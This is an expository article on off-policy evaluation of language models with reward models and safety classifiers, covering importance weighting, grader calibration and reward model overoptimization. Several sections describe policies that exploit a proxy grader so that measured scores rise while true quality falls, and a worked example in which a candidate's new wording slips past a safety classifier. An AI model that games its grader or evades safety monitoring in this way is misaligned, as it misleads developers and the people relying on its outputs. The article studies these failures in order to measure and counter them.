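# Off-policy evaluation of reward models and safety classifiers on logged data

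## How stored conversations yield a score for a new model

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new decision-making system would perform, using data that a different system produced. It developed in settings where trying out the new system is slow, expensive or risky, such as a website considering a new rule for choosing advertisements or a clinic considering a new rule for assigning treatments. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, explain that these settings share a difficulty, which is that a log shows only the outcome of the action that was taken. For example, the record of a patient who had surgery does not show what her outcome would have been on medication.

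Developers of language models have the same problem. They want to learn from large stores of past conversations whether the next model is better or safer before anyone uses it. Each record consists of a prompt, which is the whole conversation up to and including one user message, and a model's reply. Some records also include an outcome, such as a user's rating or an expert's verdict. OpenAI, for example, analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, left out temporary chats, enterprise traffic and conversations with attached files, so even this large store covers only part of what people do with ChatGPT.

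The old model is the system that produced the stored replies. Papers call it the logging policy, where a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. The candidate, or target policy, is the new system whose behaviour the developer wants to estimate. The target label is the outcome the developer cares about, such as a physician's judgement that a medical answer is sound. Target labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers usually use a grader's scores instead. A grader is any learned scorer of replies: a reward model (a network trained on human preferences to give each reply a number), a safety classifier that flags harmful text, or a language model instructed to judge replies. Held-out labels are target labels not used to train, select or tune the grader or the candidate.

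### Rescoring, reweighting and replay

Three different procedures go under the general heading of evaluating something on stored data, and they answer different questions.

Rescoring means running a new grader over stored replies. This is a sound way to test the grader if those replies have target labels. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), a study of Bing's advertising system, gives the simple parallel of measuring a new image classifier's error rate by running it on labelled pictures and averaging its mistakes. In the same way, a developer can find out how many of the unsafe stored replies a new filter would have caught. But the old model wrote all of the replies, so a higher average score from a new reward model than from its predecessor does not mean that any model's behaviour has improved.

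Reweighting keeps the stored replies and their outcomes but changes how much each one counts. A reply that the candidate would give twice as often as the old model counts double. This multiplier, called the importance weight, is the candidate's probability of the stored reply divided by the old model's.

In replay, Williams and colleagues pick user messages at random from past traffic, cut each conversation off after the chosen message, and have the candidate model write the next reply. A grader then scores this new reply, which no user has seen.

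According to Bottou and colleagues, replaying data through a changed system requires knowing every functional link between the point of change and the point of measurement. They note that reweighting requires only the probabilities that changed, but that the system must have acted with some randomness when it produced the data. For language models, replay lacks the link from the reply to the target label, and the grader supplies it. Reweighting can use real outcomes where they were stored, but it learns only from replies that the old model happened to give.

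Both approaches also leave out how people would have reacted. Bottou and colleagues explicitly ask how their system would have performed "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". In a conversation, a user who received a different third reply would probably have written a different fourth message. Williams and colleagues accept this limitation and simulate only one turn. In preliminary experiments, they found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

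### The standard estimators

An invented example shows how the usual formulas behave. Many users ask the old model the same medical question, and it refuses 90% of the time and answers 10% of the time. The candidate model would refuse half the time and answer half the time. Experts approve 40% of the refusals and 80% of the answers, so the true approval rate is 60% for the candidate and 44% for the old model. The developer does not know these approval rates and has 100 stored replies with expert verdicts.

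Write $x_i$ for the prompt in record $i$, $a_i$ for the reply, $Y_i$ for its target label, $\pi_0$ for the old model's probabilities and $\pi_1$ for the candidate's. The direct method predicts an outcome $\hat r(x,a)$ for every possible reply and averages the predictions over what the candidate would do:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi_1(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a).$$

The direct method assumes that the predictions are right, on average, for the candidate's replies. Suppose the developer's predictions are correct for refusals but put the approval rate of answers at 60% instead of 80%. The direct method then returns 50%, and more records of the same prompt will not help unless the developer refits the predictions. Dudík and colleagues point out that such errors are common because developers typically fit $\hat r$ without knowing the candidate, so it may be accurate mainly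 for replies that the candidate seldom gives. Free text has too many possible replies to sum over, so the developer draws a reply from the candidate and scores it. Replay with a grader is therefore the direct method with the grader in place of $\hat r$.

Inverse propensity scoring does without predictions and uses the importance weights $w_i=\pi_1(a_i\mid x_i)/\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)$:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,Y_i.$$

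The method assumes that the developer knows the old model's probabilities. It also assumes full support, meaning that the old model had some chance of giving every reply the candidate might give. In the example, a stored refusal has weight 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and a stored answer has weight 5. If the 100 records contain exactly 10 answers, the estimate is the correct 60%. If they happen to contain 15, the estimate rises to 79%.

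The self-normalised form divides by the total weight instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, start from the fact that the weights average one in expectation, so the average of 1.22 in the 15-answer sample shows that the sample is lopsided. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of answers corrects most of this chance imbalance and lowers the estimate from 79% to 65%. The self-normalised estimate always stays within the range of the observed outcomes, whereas the plain form can return an approval rate above 100%. It also assumes full support and known probabilities, and it has a small bias that vanishes as the sample grows. The correction depends on the weights averaging one in expectation. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate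 Policy Learning* (2024) warns that when a candidate moves outside the logged data, the denominator shrinks and the estimate rises without any evidence of better outcomes. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that subtracting the best constant from every outcome before weighting, then adding it back, does at least as well in mean squared error once the sample is large.

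The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the weighted records to correct its predictions:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi_1(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)+w_i\big(Y_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The doubly robust estimator assumes full support. Dudík and colleagues show that it is unbiased if either the predictions or the old model's probabilities are accurate. In the example, the faulty predictions give 50%, and the correction adds the missing ten percentage points.

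| Estimator | 10 answers among 100 records | 15 answers among 100 records |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method, with faulty predictions | 50% | 50% |
| Inverse propensity scoring | 60% | 79% |
| Self-normalised | 60% | 65% |
| Doubly robust, with the same faulty predictions | 60% | 65% |

The weights for real replies are far more extreme than this. To compute the probability of a stored reply, a developer feeds it through each model and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that models write in. If the candidate gives each token a probability 2% higher than the original model does, a 300-token reply has a weight of about 380. If each probability is 2% lower, the weight is about 0.002.

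The usual gauge of this problem is the effective sample size:

$$\widehat{\text{ESS}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With 10 answers and 90 refusals, the effective sample size formula gives 36, so the 100 old records are about as informative as 36 fresh ones from the candidate. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) reconstructs the derivation and finds that the formula is a much looser approximation than its popularity suggests. It is meant to approximate the number of direct samples that would estimate the average equally well. That number depends on the outcome being averaged, but the formula assumes that the outcome can be ignored. The same weights can therefore work well for estimating the average length of replies and be useless for estimating the rate of a rare harm. The formula also never gives a value below one, even when the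 true variance is infinite.

The effective sample size also doesn't show whether replies are missing from the store. Suppose the candidate writes half its replies in a format that the old model never used and otherwise behaves exactly as before. Every stored reply then has a weight of 0.5. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 100%, even though the store contains nothing about half of the candidate's behaviour. Inverse propensity scoring leaves out exactly what the missing replies would have contributed, as Sachdeva, Su and Joachims showed in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020). The average weight is a better clue to the gap, since it is 0.5 instead of the expected 1.

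Bottou and colleagues use the average weight to bound what the logged data can't measure. They drop every record whose weight exceeds a limit, in practice the fifth-largest weight in the data, and then bound how much the behavior not covered by the remaining records could add to the new model's score. If outcomes lie between 0 and $M$ and the remaining weights average $\bar W$, the missing part adds between 0 and $M(1-\bar W)$. For the half-new candidate, with outcomes scored from 0 to 1, that range is 0 to 0.5. Collecting more records from the old model will reduce the ordinary sampling error but won't narrow this range.

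### Measured gain and real gain

All of these estimators need outcomes. If the stored outcomes are a grader's scores, even perfect weights recover only the average score that the grader would give the candidate. The possible gap between that average and the true average outcome follows from a short piece of algebra.

Let $f$ be the grader's score for a reply and $Y$ its target label, both on the same scale. Let $\mathbb E_0$ and $\mathbb E_1$ stand for averages over the old model's replies and the candidate's. The measured gain is $\mathbb E_1[f]-\mathbb E_0[f]$ and the real gain is $\mathbb E_1[Y]-\mathbb E_0[Y]$. Subtract the real gain from the measured one and collect the terms that belong to each model:

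$$\text{measured gain}-\text{real gain}=\mathbb E_0[Y-f]-\mathbb E_1[Y-f].$$

The residual $Y-f$ is the part of the target label that the grader's score does not explain. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) state the result for a single model, where the error in the model's estimated value equals its average residual. Applying this to two models and subtracting gives the equation above, which holds for any grader and any pair of models because it only rearranges averages.

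A grader's errors distort a comparison when the average residual differs between the two models' replies, so overrating every reply by the same amount does no harm. Developers often calibrate a grader first by collecting target labels for some of the old model's replies and adjusting the scores until the average residual on those replies is zero. Any false gain then comes entirely from the candidate's replies. It is zero only if the calibration transports, meaning that the average residual is also zero on the candidate's replies. Landesberg and Narayan propose testing this with a small labelled sample from each candidate.

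So a high rate of agreement with experts on the old model's replies, the figure a developer is most likely to have, does not determine the second term. If the average residual on the candidate's replies were zero, the grader's average score for the candidate would be correct, but its averages for subgroups could still be wrong. For example, the grader could overrate the candidate's medical replies and underrate its legal ones by amounts that cancel.

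The identity also explains the doubly robust estimator, whose correction term estimates the candidate's average residual by reweighting the old model's labelled replies. This works to the extent that the old model wrote replies like the candidate's. Labelling some of the candidate's own replies provides an estimate of the same quantity without reweighting.

### Four causes of a false gain

A developer who compares this month's average score with last month's may be comparing easy prompts with hard ones. Bottou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a medical example. One treatment for kidney stones succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%, yet surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%), because doctors had given the less invasive treatment mostly to patients with small stones. Easier prompts can likewise raise the average score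 without any contribution from the new model, even if the target labels are correct, the grader makes no errors and both residuals are zero. Giving both models the same prompts removes this cause from the comparison, but it does not guarantee that the candidate will receive those prompts after release.

Even when the prompts and grader stay the same, the candidate can write in a new style, such as at greater length or in a more flattering tone, and the grader's error on that style can differ from its error on the old one. Landesberg and Narayan distinguish this from a shift in the prompts. The identity is most useful in this case because the change in the grader's error appears directly as a difference between the two average residuals.

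The candidate may behave differently in the test than in service because the test environment differs, for instance if a search tool returns different results or the software that generates the replies has other settings. An expert who labels the test replies will not notice, since the labels are correct for those replies. To isolate the problem after release, Williams and colleagues replay a model on prompts from its own deployment and compare the result with the rate they measured in service. The model and prompts are the same on both sides, so the environment is the most likely cause of any difference. Comparing this replay with one of the same model on its predecessor's prompts isolates the effect of the older prompts.

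**A changed grader.** Suppose the developer scored the old model with grader $f_0$ and the candidate with a revised version $f_1$. The measured gain splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E_1[f_1]-\mathbb E_0[f_0]=\big(\mathbb E_1[f_0]-\mathbb E_0[f_0]\big)+\mathbb E_1[f_1-f_0].$$

The last term comes only from revising the grader. A new threshold, a reworded instruction to the judge or an unannounced update to the judge's underlying model is enough to produce it. Rescoring the old replies with the new grader makes the two models' scores comparable again. Williams and colleagues guard against the problem by freezing the grader's instructions before forecasting and running the same graders on real traffic after release.

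### A fall of 29% that did not happen

In this example, an old model and a candidate each give unsafe replies 2% of the time. Both use the same prompts, test environment and safety classifier. The classifier catches 80% of the old model's unsafe replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of safe ones.

Of 100,000 replies from the old model, 2,000 are unsafe. The classifier flags 1,600 of these and 490 of the 98,000 safe replies, a total of 2,090, so the measured unsafe rate is 2.09%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general relation, in which the flagged share equals the catch rate times the true unsafe rate, plus the false-alarm rate times the share of replies that are safe.

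The candidate also gives 2,000 unsafe replies in 100,000, but half of them use a new wording that the classifier catches only 20% of the time. The classifier now flags 800 unsafe replies with the familiar wording, 200 with the new wording and 490 safe replies, for a total of 1,490. The measured rate is therefore 1.49%, which is 29% lower than the old model's, even though both models give unsafe replies at the same rate.

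The identity accounts for the whole difference. The average residual is 2.00 − 2.09 = −0.09 percentage points for the old model and 2.00 − 1.49 = +0.51 for the candidate. Subtracting the candidate's residual from the old model's gives −0.60, the size of the measured fall. With 100,000 replies from each model, the fall is about ten times its standard error, so it would easily pass a significance test, and a larger sample would only make the developer more confident in it.

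One might hope to repair the figures by correcting for the classifier's known mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a classical formula for this, the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{flagged rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

For the old model, the correction gives the right rate, (2.09% − 0.5%) / (80% − 0.5%) = 2.00%. With the same 80% catch rate, it gives 1.25% for the candidate, which increases the apparent fall from 29% to 38%. With the candidate's own catch rate of 50%, it gives the correct 2.00%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies the general error as using one shared calibration for different models. Because the correction divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, it enlarges any mismatch, especially when the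 grader is weak.

To find that the rate is 50%, an expert has to label many of the candidate's replies. A random sample of 200 would contain, on average, four unsafe replies, including two that the classifier missed. That is far too few to tell whether the classifier is worse or the result is due to chance.

A coverage test checks whether the stored data contain the prompts and replies that the candidate would produce, which here means whether the old model ever used the new wording. Comparing the grader's scores with held-out labels on both models' replies shows whether its average residual is the same for each model. Constrained relabelling (a descriptive term for a family of methods, not a standard name) checks whether a gain remains when stored records are relabelled under rules, fixed in advance, on which records may change and how.

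## Reward models whose scores rise while true quality falls

Some researchers avoid the cost of target labels by using a task whose true score a computer can calculate, such as a video game. Others use a large model in place of human experts. Both approaches let researchers plot measured and real gain side by side throughout training.

### A frozen reward model in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine Atari games without showing them the score. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a reward model learned from these comparisons to rate stretches of play. In most runs the annotator was a program that chose according to the true game score, so the researchers could check the reward model against that score. The annotator kept labelling clips of the agent's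 latest play throughout training, up to 6,800 labels in all.

The researchers then took the reward model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent from scratch on its rewards. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents trained with continuing feedback, even though a finished reward model ought to make the task easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

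The frozen reward model had learned from the first agent's play, but the second agent reached situations that the first had not. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reprints one of these curves and explains that a reward model has to be accurate in states the agent has never visited, whereas learned models usually give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they trained on. Continuing feedback helps because the annotator can mark down an exploit once it becomes common in the agent's play. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops of this kind during ordinary training, but persistent ones only when they froze the feedback. Their plots of the collapse show one run per game, so they establish that it happens but give little evidence of how often.

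### Gold scores and proxy scores for language models

For language models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and defined its score as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. In the terms used so far, the proxy is the grader and the gold score is the target label.

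They then raised the proxy's score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the starting model writes n replies and the researchers keep the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, they repeatedly adjust the model itself so that it writes higher-scoring replies. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's replies, of the logarithm of the importance weight:

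$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb E_1\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_1(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\right].$$

For best-of-n they computed it as $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which gives 1.8 for 16 replies and 5.9 for 1,000. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and the starting model's gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

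The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how steeply quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Setting the slope to zero shows that the gold score under best-of-n peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the starting model's level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to the starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy's score kept rising past these peaks, roughly in proportion to $d$.

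The researchers found these formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the gold scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails close to the starting model. A similar decline appears even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to results from methods that train a model directly on preference data. With GPT-4's verdicts used as the measure of true quality, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

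Scores on single prompts are much noisier than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy ranked "A sponge" highest among 10 replies, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 replies, it ranked a sentence about a tornado highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000 replies, it ranked a passage about potholes highest. That passage's gold score of 0.55 was higher than the score for the correct answer, "A sponge", so the gold model also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiment is that it measures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not any gap between the labels and what people want.

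### What larger proxies and more labels bought

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of proxy size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold $\alpha$ constant across all sizes and let only $\beta$ vary, so a larger proxy mainly delayed and softened the decline. The size of the model being optimised mattered less than they had expected. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than a 1.2-billion one because it started better, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

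More comparisons also helped once there were more than about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons changed the gold score substantially, whereas reusing the same 2,000 four times had no effect.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the law that governs the number of comparisons, which the 2022 experiments had left unclear. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. In a simplified setting where true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that no method can achieve a real gain above

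$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D_{\mathrm{KL}},\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further from the starting model than the labels support therefore cannot raise this ceiling. In the experiments, the highest gold gain from best-of-n grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$ as $M$ went from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy the fit explained 99.2% of the variation, but plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so those data hardly separate the two. The practical message is the same under either. Repeating the improvement obtained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 150 million comparisons under the second law and 1.2 billion under the first.

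Gao and colleagues found that developers cannot use distance from the old model to judge how far to trust the grader across different optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in quality. A model can change a lot in ways that don't affect the score, or make a small change that exploits the grader. Penalising KL divergence during training raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty's effect therefore resembled stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

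### Why selection favours the grader's errors

Aouad and colleagues liken reward optimisation to using noisy comparisons to pick the best of a series of random draws. To see how this can produce a false gain, suppose a model writes 16 replies to a prompt. Their true quality $Y$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The grader's score is $f=Y+Z$, where the error $Z$ is independent of $Y$ and has the same distribution. The average error on a randomly chosen reply is zero, so this grader would look unbiased on the old model's replies.

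Now the developer keeps the reply with the highest score. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so the winner's expected score is 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Its expected true quality comes from a formula that Gao and colleagues prove for this case:

$$\mathbb E[Y\mid f]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}\,f=\frac f2 .$$

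The expected true quality is therefore 1.25. A reply can win because it is good or because the grader overrates it, and with equal variances, true quality and grader error each contribute half of the winning score on average. The average residual has fallen from zero to −1.25, although the grader has not changed.

New expert labels for the winning replies will average 1.25. The experts' random mistakes cancel out because they did not affect which replies won. Scoring the replies again with the same grader gives 2.50 again, because the grader's error comes from the text of the reply, which has not changed. If the grader's output is partly random, averaging repeated passes reduces only the random part of the error. A different grader's average falls between 1.25 and 2.50. If its errors have the same variance as the first grader's and a correlation of $\rho$ with them, it will score the winners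 at $1.25(1+\rho)$ on average, or 2.00 when the correlation is 0.6.

In this example, true quality still rises with the score, but only half as fast, and calibration on labelled replies from the old model would reveal that factor of one half. In the 2022 experiments, however, the gold scores fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps. Calibration on the old model's replies can't reveal this error because they don't include the overlong answers.

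Another use for fresh labels is retraining the grader, as in the Atari runs with continuing feedback. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, with a newly trained proxy in each, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Retraining also does not reduce the part of the error captured by $\alpha$, which includes the error from selecting replies that scored well by chance.

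### A language model as judge

Many developers now train on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for each prompt, and have a language model check which criteria a reply meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters this way on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, grade replies to a separate set of test questions, and they treated Sonnet's verdicts as the gold score.

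For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 percentage points to as much as 44. If the gold judge is right, up to 15 points of the rise in the training judge's score over that stretch were therefore false. The gold score on medical questions fell only modestly, to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. On science questions it fell by more than 21 points, from 67.5% to about 46%.

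As a remedy, Yang and colleagues randomly remove a share of every rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step, always leaving at least three. All replies to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A stock format that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well-organized", is rewarded for it only on the steps that include that criterion. Evaluation still uses the full rubric.

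| Questions and model size | Peak gold score, no dropout | Steps 400–600, no dropout | Steps 400–600, about 30% dropped | Steps 400–600, about 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Medical, 4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Medical, 1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Science, 8B | 67.5% | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science, 4B | 63.2% | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
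| Science, 1.7B | 50.3% | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. With half the criteria removed, the 8-billion-parameter science model still lost 16.4 points from its peak. In every row, stopping the ordinary run at its peak gold score would have produced a better model than dropout did later in training. Stopping there requires gold labels during training and a separate held-out set to estimate the chosen model's quality.

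The gains on medical questions are also hard to distinguish from chance, because nearly every figure in the table comes from a single training run. The researchers trained only the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria removed. One run averaged 26.2% and the other 23.1%, slightly below the 23.2% without dropout. The evidence for block dropout, which removes similarly worded criteria together, is uncertain for the same reason. Yang and colleagues report that it beat ordinary dropout at every model size, including by 2.8 points for this model, but the 2.8-point figure compares the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, block dropout scored lower, at 25.1% against 26.2%. The larger effects on science questions seem more reliable, though they also lack repeat runs.

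The gold judge may also be an unreliable measure of true quality. A bias in either judge that grows as the replies change could make one curve fall while the other rises, though a constant bias could not. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a growing bias, but they have other evidence that the replies got worse. Late in ordinary training, replies consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science reply ran to the length limit.

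### Candidates that never trained against the grader

All these experiments trained a model towards high scores from the grader under test, or on preference data of the same kind. They show how badly a grader can fail under that pressure, but not how often it fails on candidates trained in other ways. Individual cases, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, don't establish that rate either. A grader can still misjudge a candidate that never trained against it, but that candidate's training did not specifically select for errors that raise the score.

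Choosing which model to release can bring the pressure back. A developer who scores 16 versions of a model and releases the highest-scoring one is doing best-of-16 selection on models instead of replies. The grader's error in each version's average score takes the place of $Z$. How much this inflates the winner's score depends on how widely those errors vary compared with the real differences between the versions. If the versions are about equally good, most of the winner's apparent advantage will be error.

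### Ensembles of reward models

Averaging several graders should cancel some of their idiosyncratic errors. Suppose each grader's error has variance 1, as in the best-of-16 example, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. The average error of $k$ graders then has variance $\rho+(1-\rho)/k$, which approaches $\rho$ as $k$ grows.

| Graders averaged | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality |
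|---|---|---|
| One | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Five, independent errors | 1.93 | 1.61 |
| Five, errors correlated at 0.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 |
| Unlimited number, errors correlated at 0.5 | 2.16 | 1.44 |

How correlated real graders are depends on how they were trained. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the same language model from five random seeds at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each copy. The 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. On a summarisation task, for instance, the largest ones averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 replies, they picked different ones more than half the time, in both summarisation and dialogue. Reward models with nearly the same accuracy on stored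 data thus made different errors on the replies that selection favours.

Ensembles of five reward models outperformed single models, and ensembles whose members were pretrained separately outperformed those whose members differed only in their final training. Models that shared a pretraining run tended to overrate the same winning replies, which matters to anyone who uses a second reward model to check the first. Eisenstein and colleagues note that an earlier test of this kind may have understated the problem because its two models used separate preference labels but the same pretraining data.

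Even the more diverse ensembles did not correct errors that all their members shared. Summarization models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for general quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock answer formats. Such errors may come from the preference data, in which case adding a reward model with another random seed will not remove them. Disagreement among reward models is a useful sign that a candidate model's replies are unlike the training data, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the scores are right.

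Pretraining several models is expensive, so later designs share more between ensemble members. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several of these designs, including multiple output layers on one network, sets of small add-on modules, and averaging the parameters of separately trained reward models. In one comparison it cites, the add-on modules resisted exploitation better than the multiple output layers. The 2023 results imply a risk for all of these designs, because members that share more of a network are likely to share more of its mistakes.

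*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, so accuracy could be measured without relying on another model's opinion. The reward came from the judgements of an ensemble of language models. It rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, as had happened with a single evaluator.

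## Logged decisions that lack the new policy's choices

Even when the log stores the target labels themselves, so that no grader is involved, a developer sometimes cannot tell whether a candidate is better. This happens when the old policy never took some of the actions that the candidate would take, a condition known as deficient support. Sachdeva and colleagues consider it common in real systems. A film service may give only a small part of its catalogue any chance of being recommended, and old policies tend to avoid actions with poor outcomes. The gap is larger for language models, because a log contains hardly any of the exact replies that a candidate would write.

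### What weighting leaves out

Call an action unlogged if the old policy had no chance of taking it in that situation. For a situation $x$, let $U(x)$ be the set of unlogged actions and $r(x,a)$ the true average outcome of action $a$. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that inverse propensity scoring misses the candidate's true value by

$$\text{bias}=-\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_{a\in U(x)}\pi_1(a\mid x)\,r(x,a)\Big].$$

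For each logged action, the importance weight replaces the old policy's probability with the candidate's, so the action contributes the right amount on average. An unlogged action contributes nothing, which has the same effect as setting its outcome to zero.

Whether zero is a cautious value depends on the scale. If 1 stands for a success, zero is the worst possible outcome and the estimate is too low. But if the developer counts unsafe replies, zero is the best possible outcome, and the candidate is scored as perfectly safe on choices missing from the log. When Sachdeva and colleagues shifted the rewards in one experiment from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, the policies they trained with plain weighting became much worse, although the data were otherwise the same.

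They also give an example of how badly such training can go. With rewards between −1 and 0, a policy worth −0.7 that puts 60% of its choices on unlogged actions can get the same estimate as a policy worth −0.1. For instance, if the unlogged actions are all worth −1 and the logged ones −0.25, the unlogged actions contribute −0.6 to the first policy's value and the logged ones −0.1, but weighting counts only the −0.1.

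### One unlogged action, five answers

Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the old policy has an average outcome of 0.50. The candidate chooses logged actions 70% of the time, with an average outcome of 0.6. The other 30% of the time, it chooses an action that the old policy never took and whose true average outcome is 0.2. The candidate's true value is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48, so releasing it would make outcomes slightly worse.

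The log contains enough information to estimate the first term, 0.42, but none about the second, so each estimator substitutes its own value for it.

| Method | Implied value of the unlogged action | Estimate for the candidate | Apparent change from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.2 | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| Inverse propensity scoring | 0 | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.6 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
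| Regression that guesses 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.63 | +0.13 |
| Inverse propensity scoring, counting failures | 1 | 0.72 | +0.22 |

Self-normalised weighting divides 0.42 by the average weight of 0.7, which assumes that the unlogged action is as good as the logged ones. The regression was fitted only to the old policy's actions, and its prediction for the unlogged action is too high. The doubly robust estimator with the same regression also gives 0.63, because no record of the unlogged action exists to correct that prediction. In the last row, the developer estimates a failure rate of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and subtracts it from one. Plain weighting gets the direction right in the second row only by luck, since it would return 0.42 even if the unlogged action always succeeded.

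Bottou and colleagues use the average weight to calculate bounds. Here, the lower bound is 0.42, which assumes the unlogged action always fails, and the upper bound is 0.72, which assumes it always succeeds. Because 0.50 lies between them, a developer cannot tell from the log whether the candidate is better or worse.

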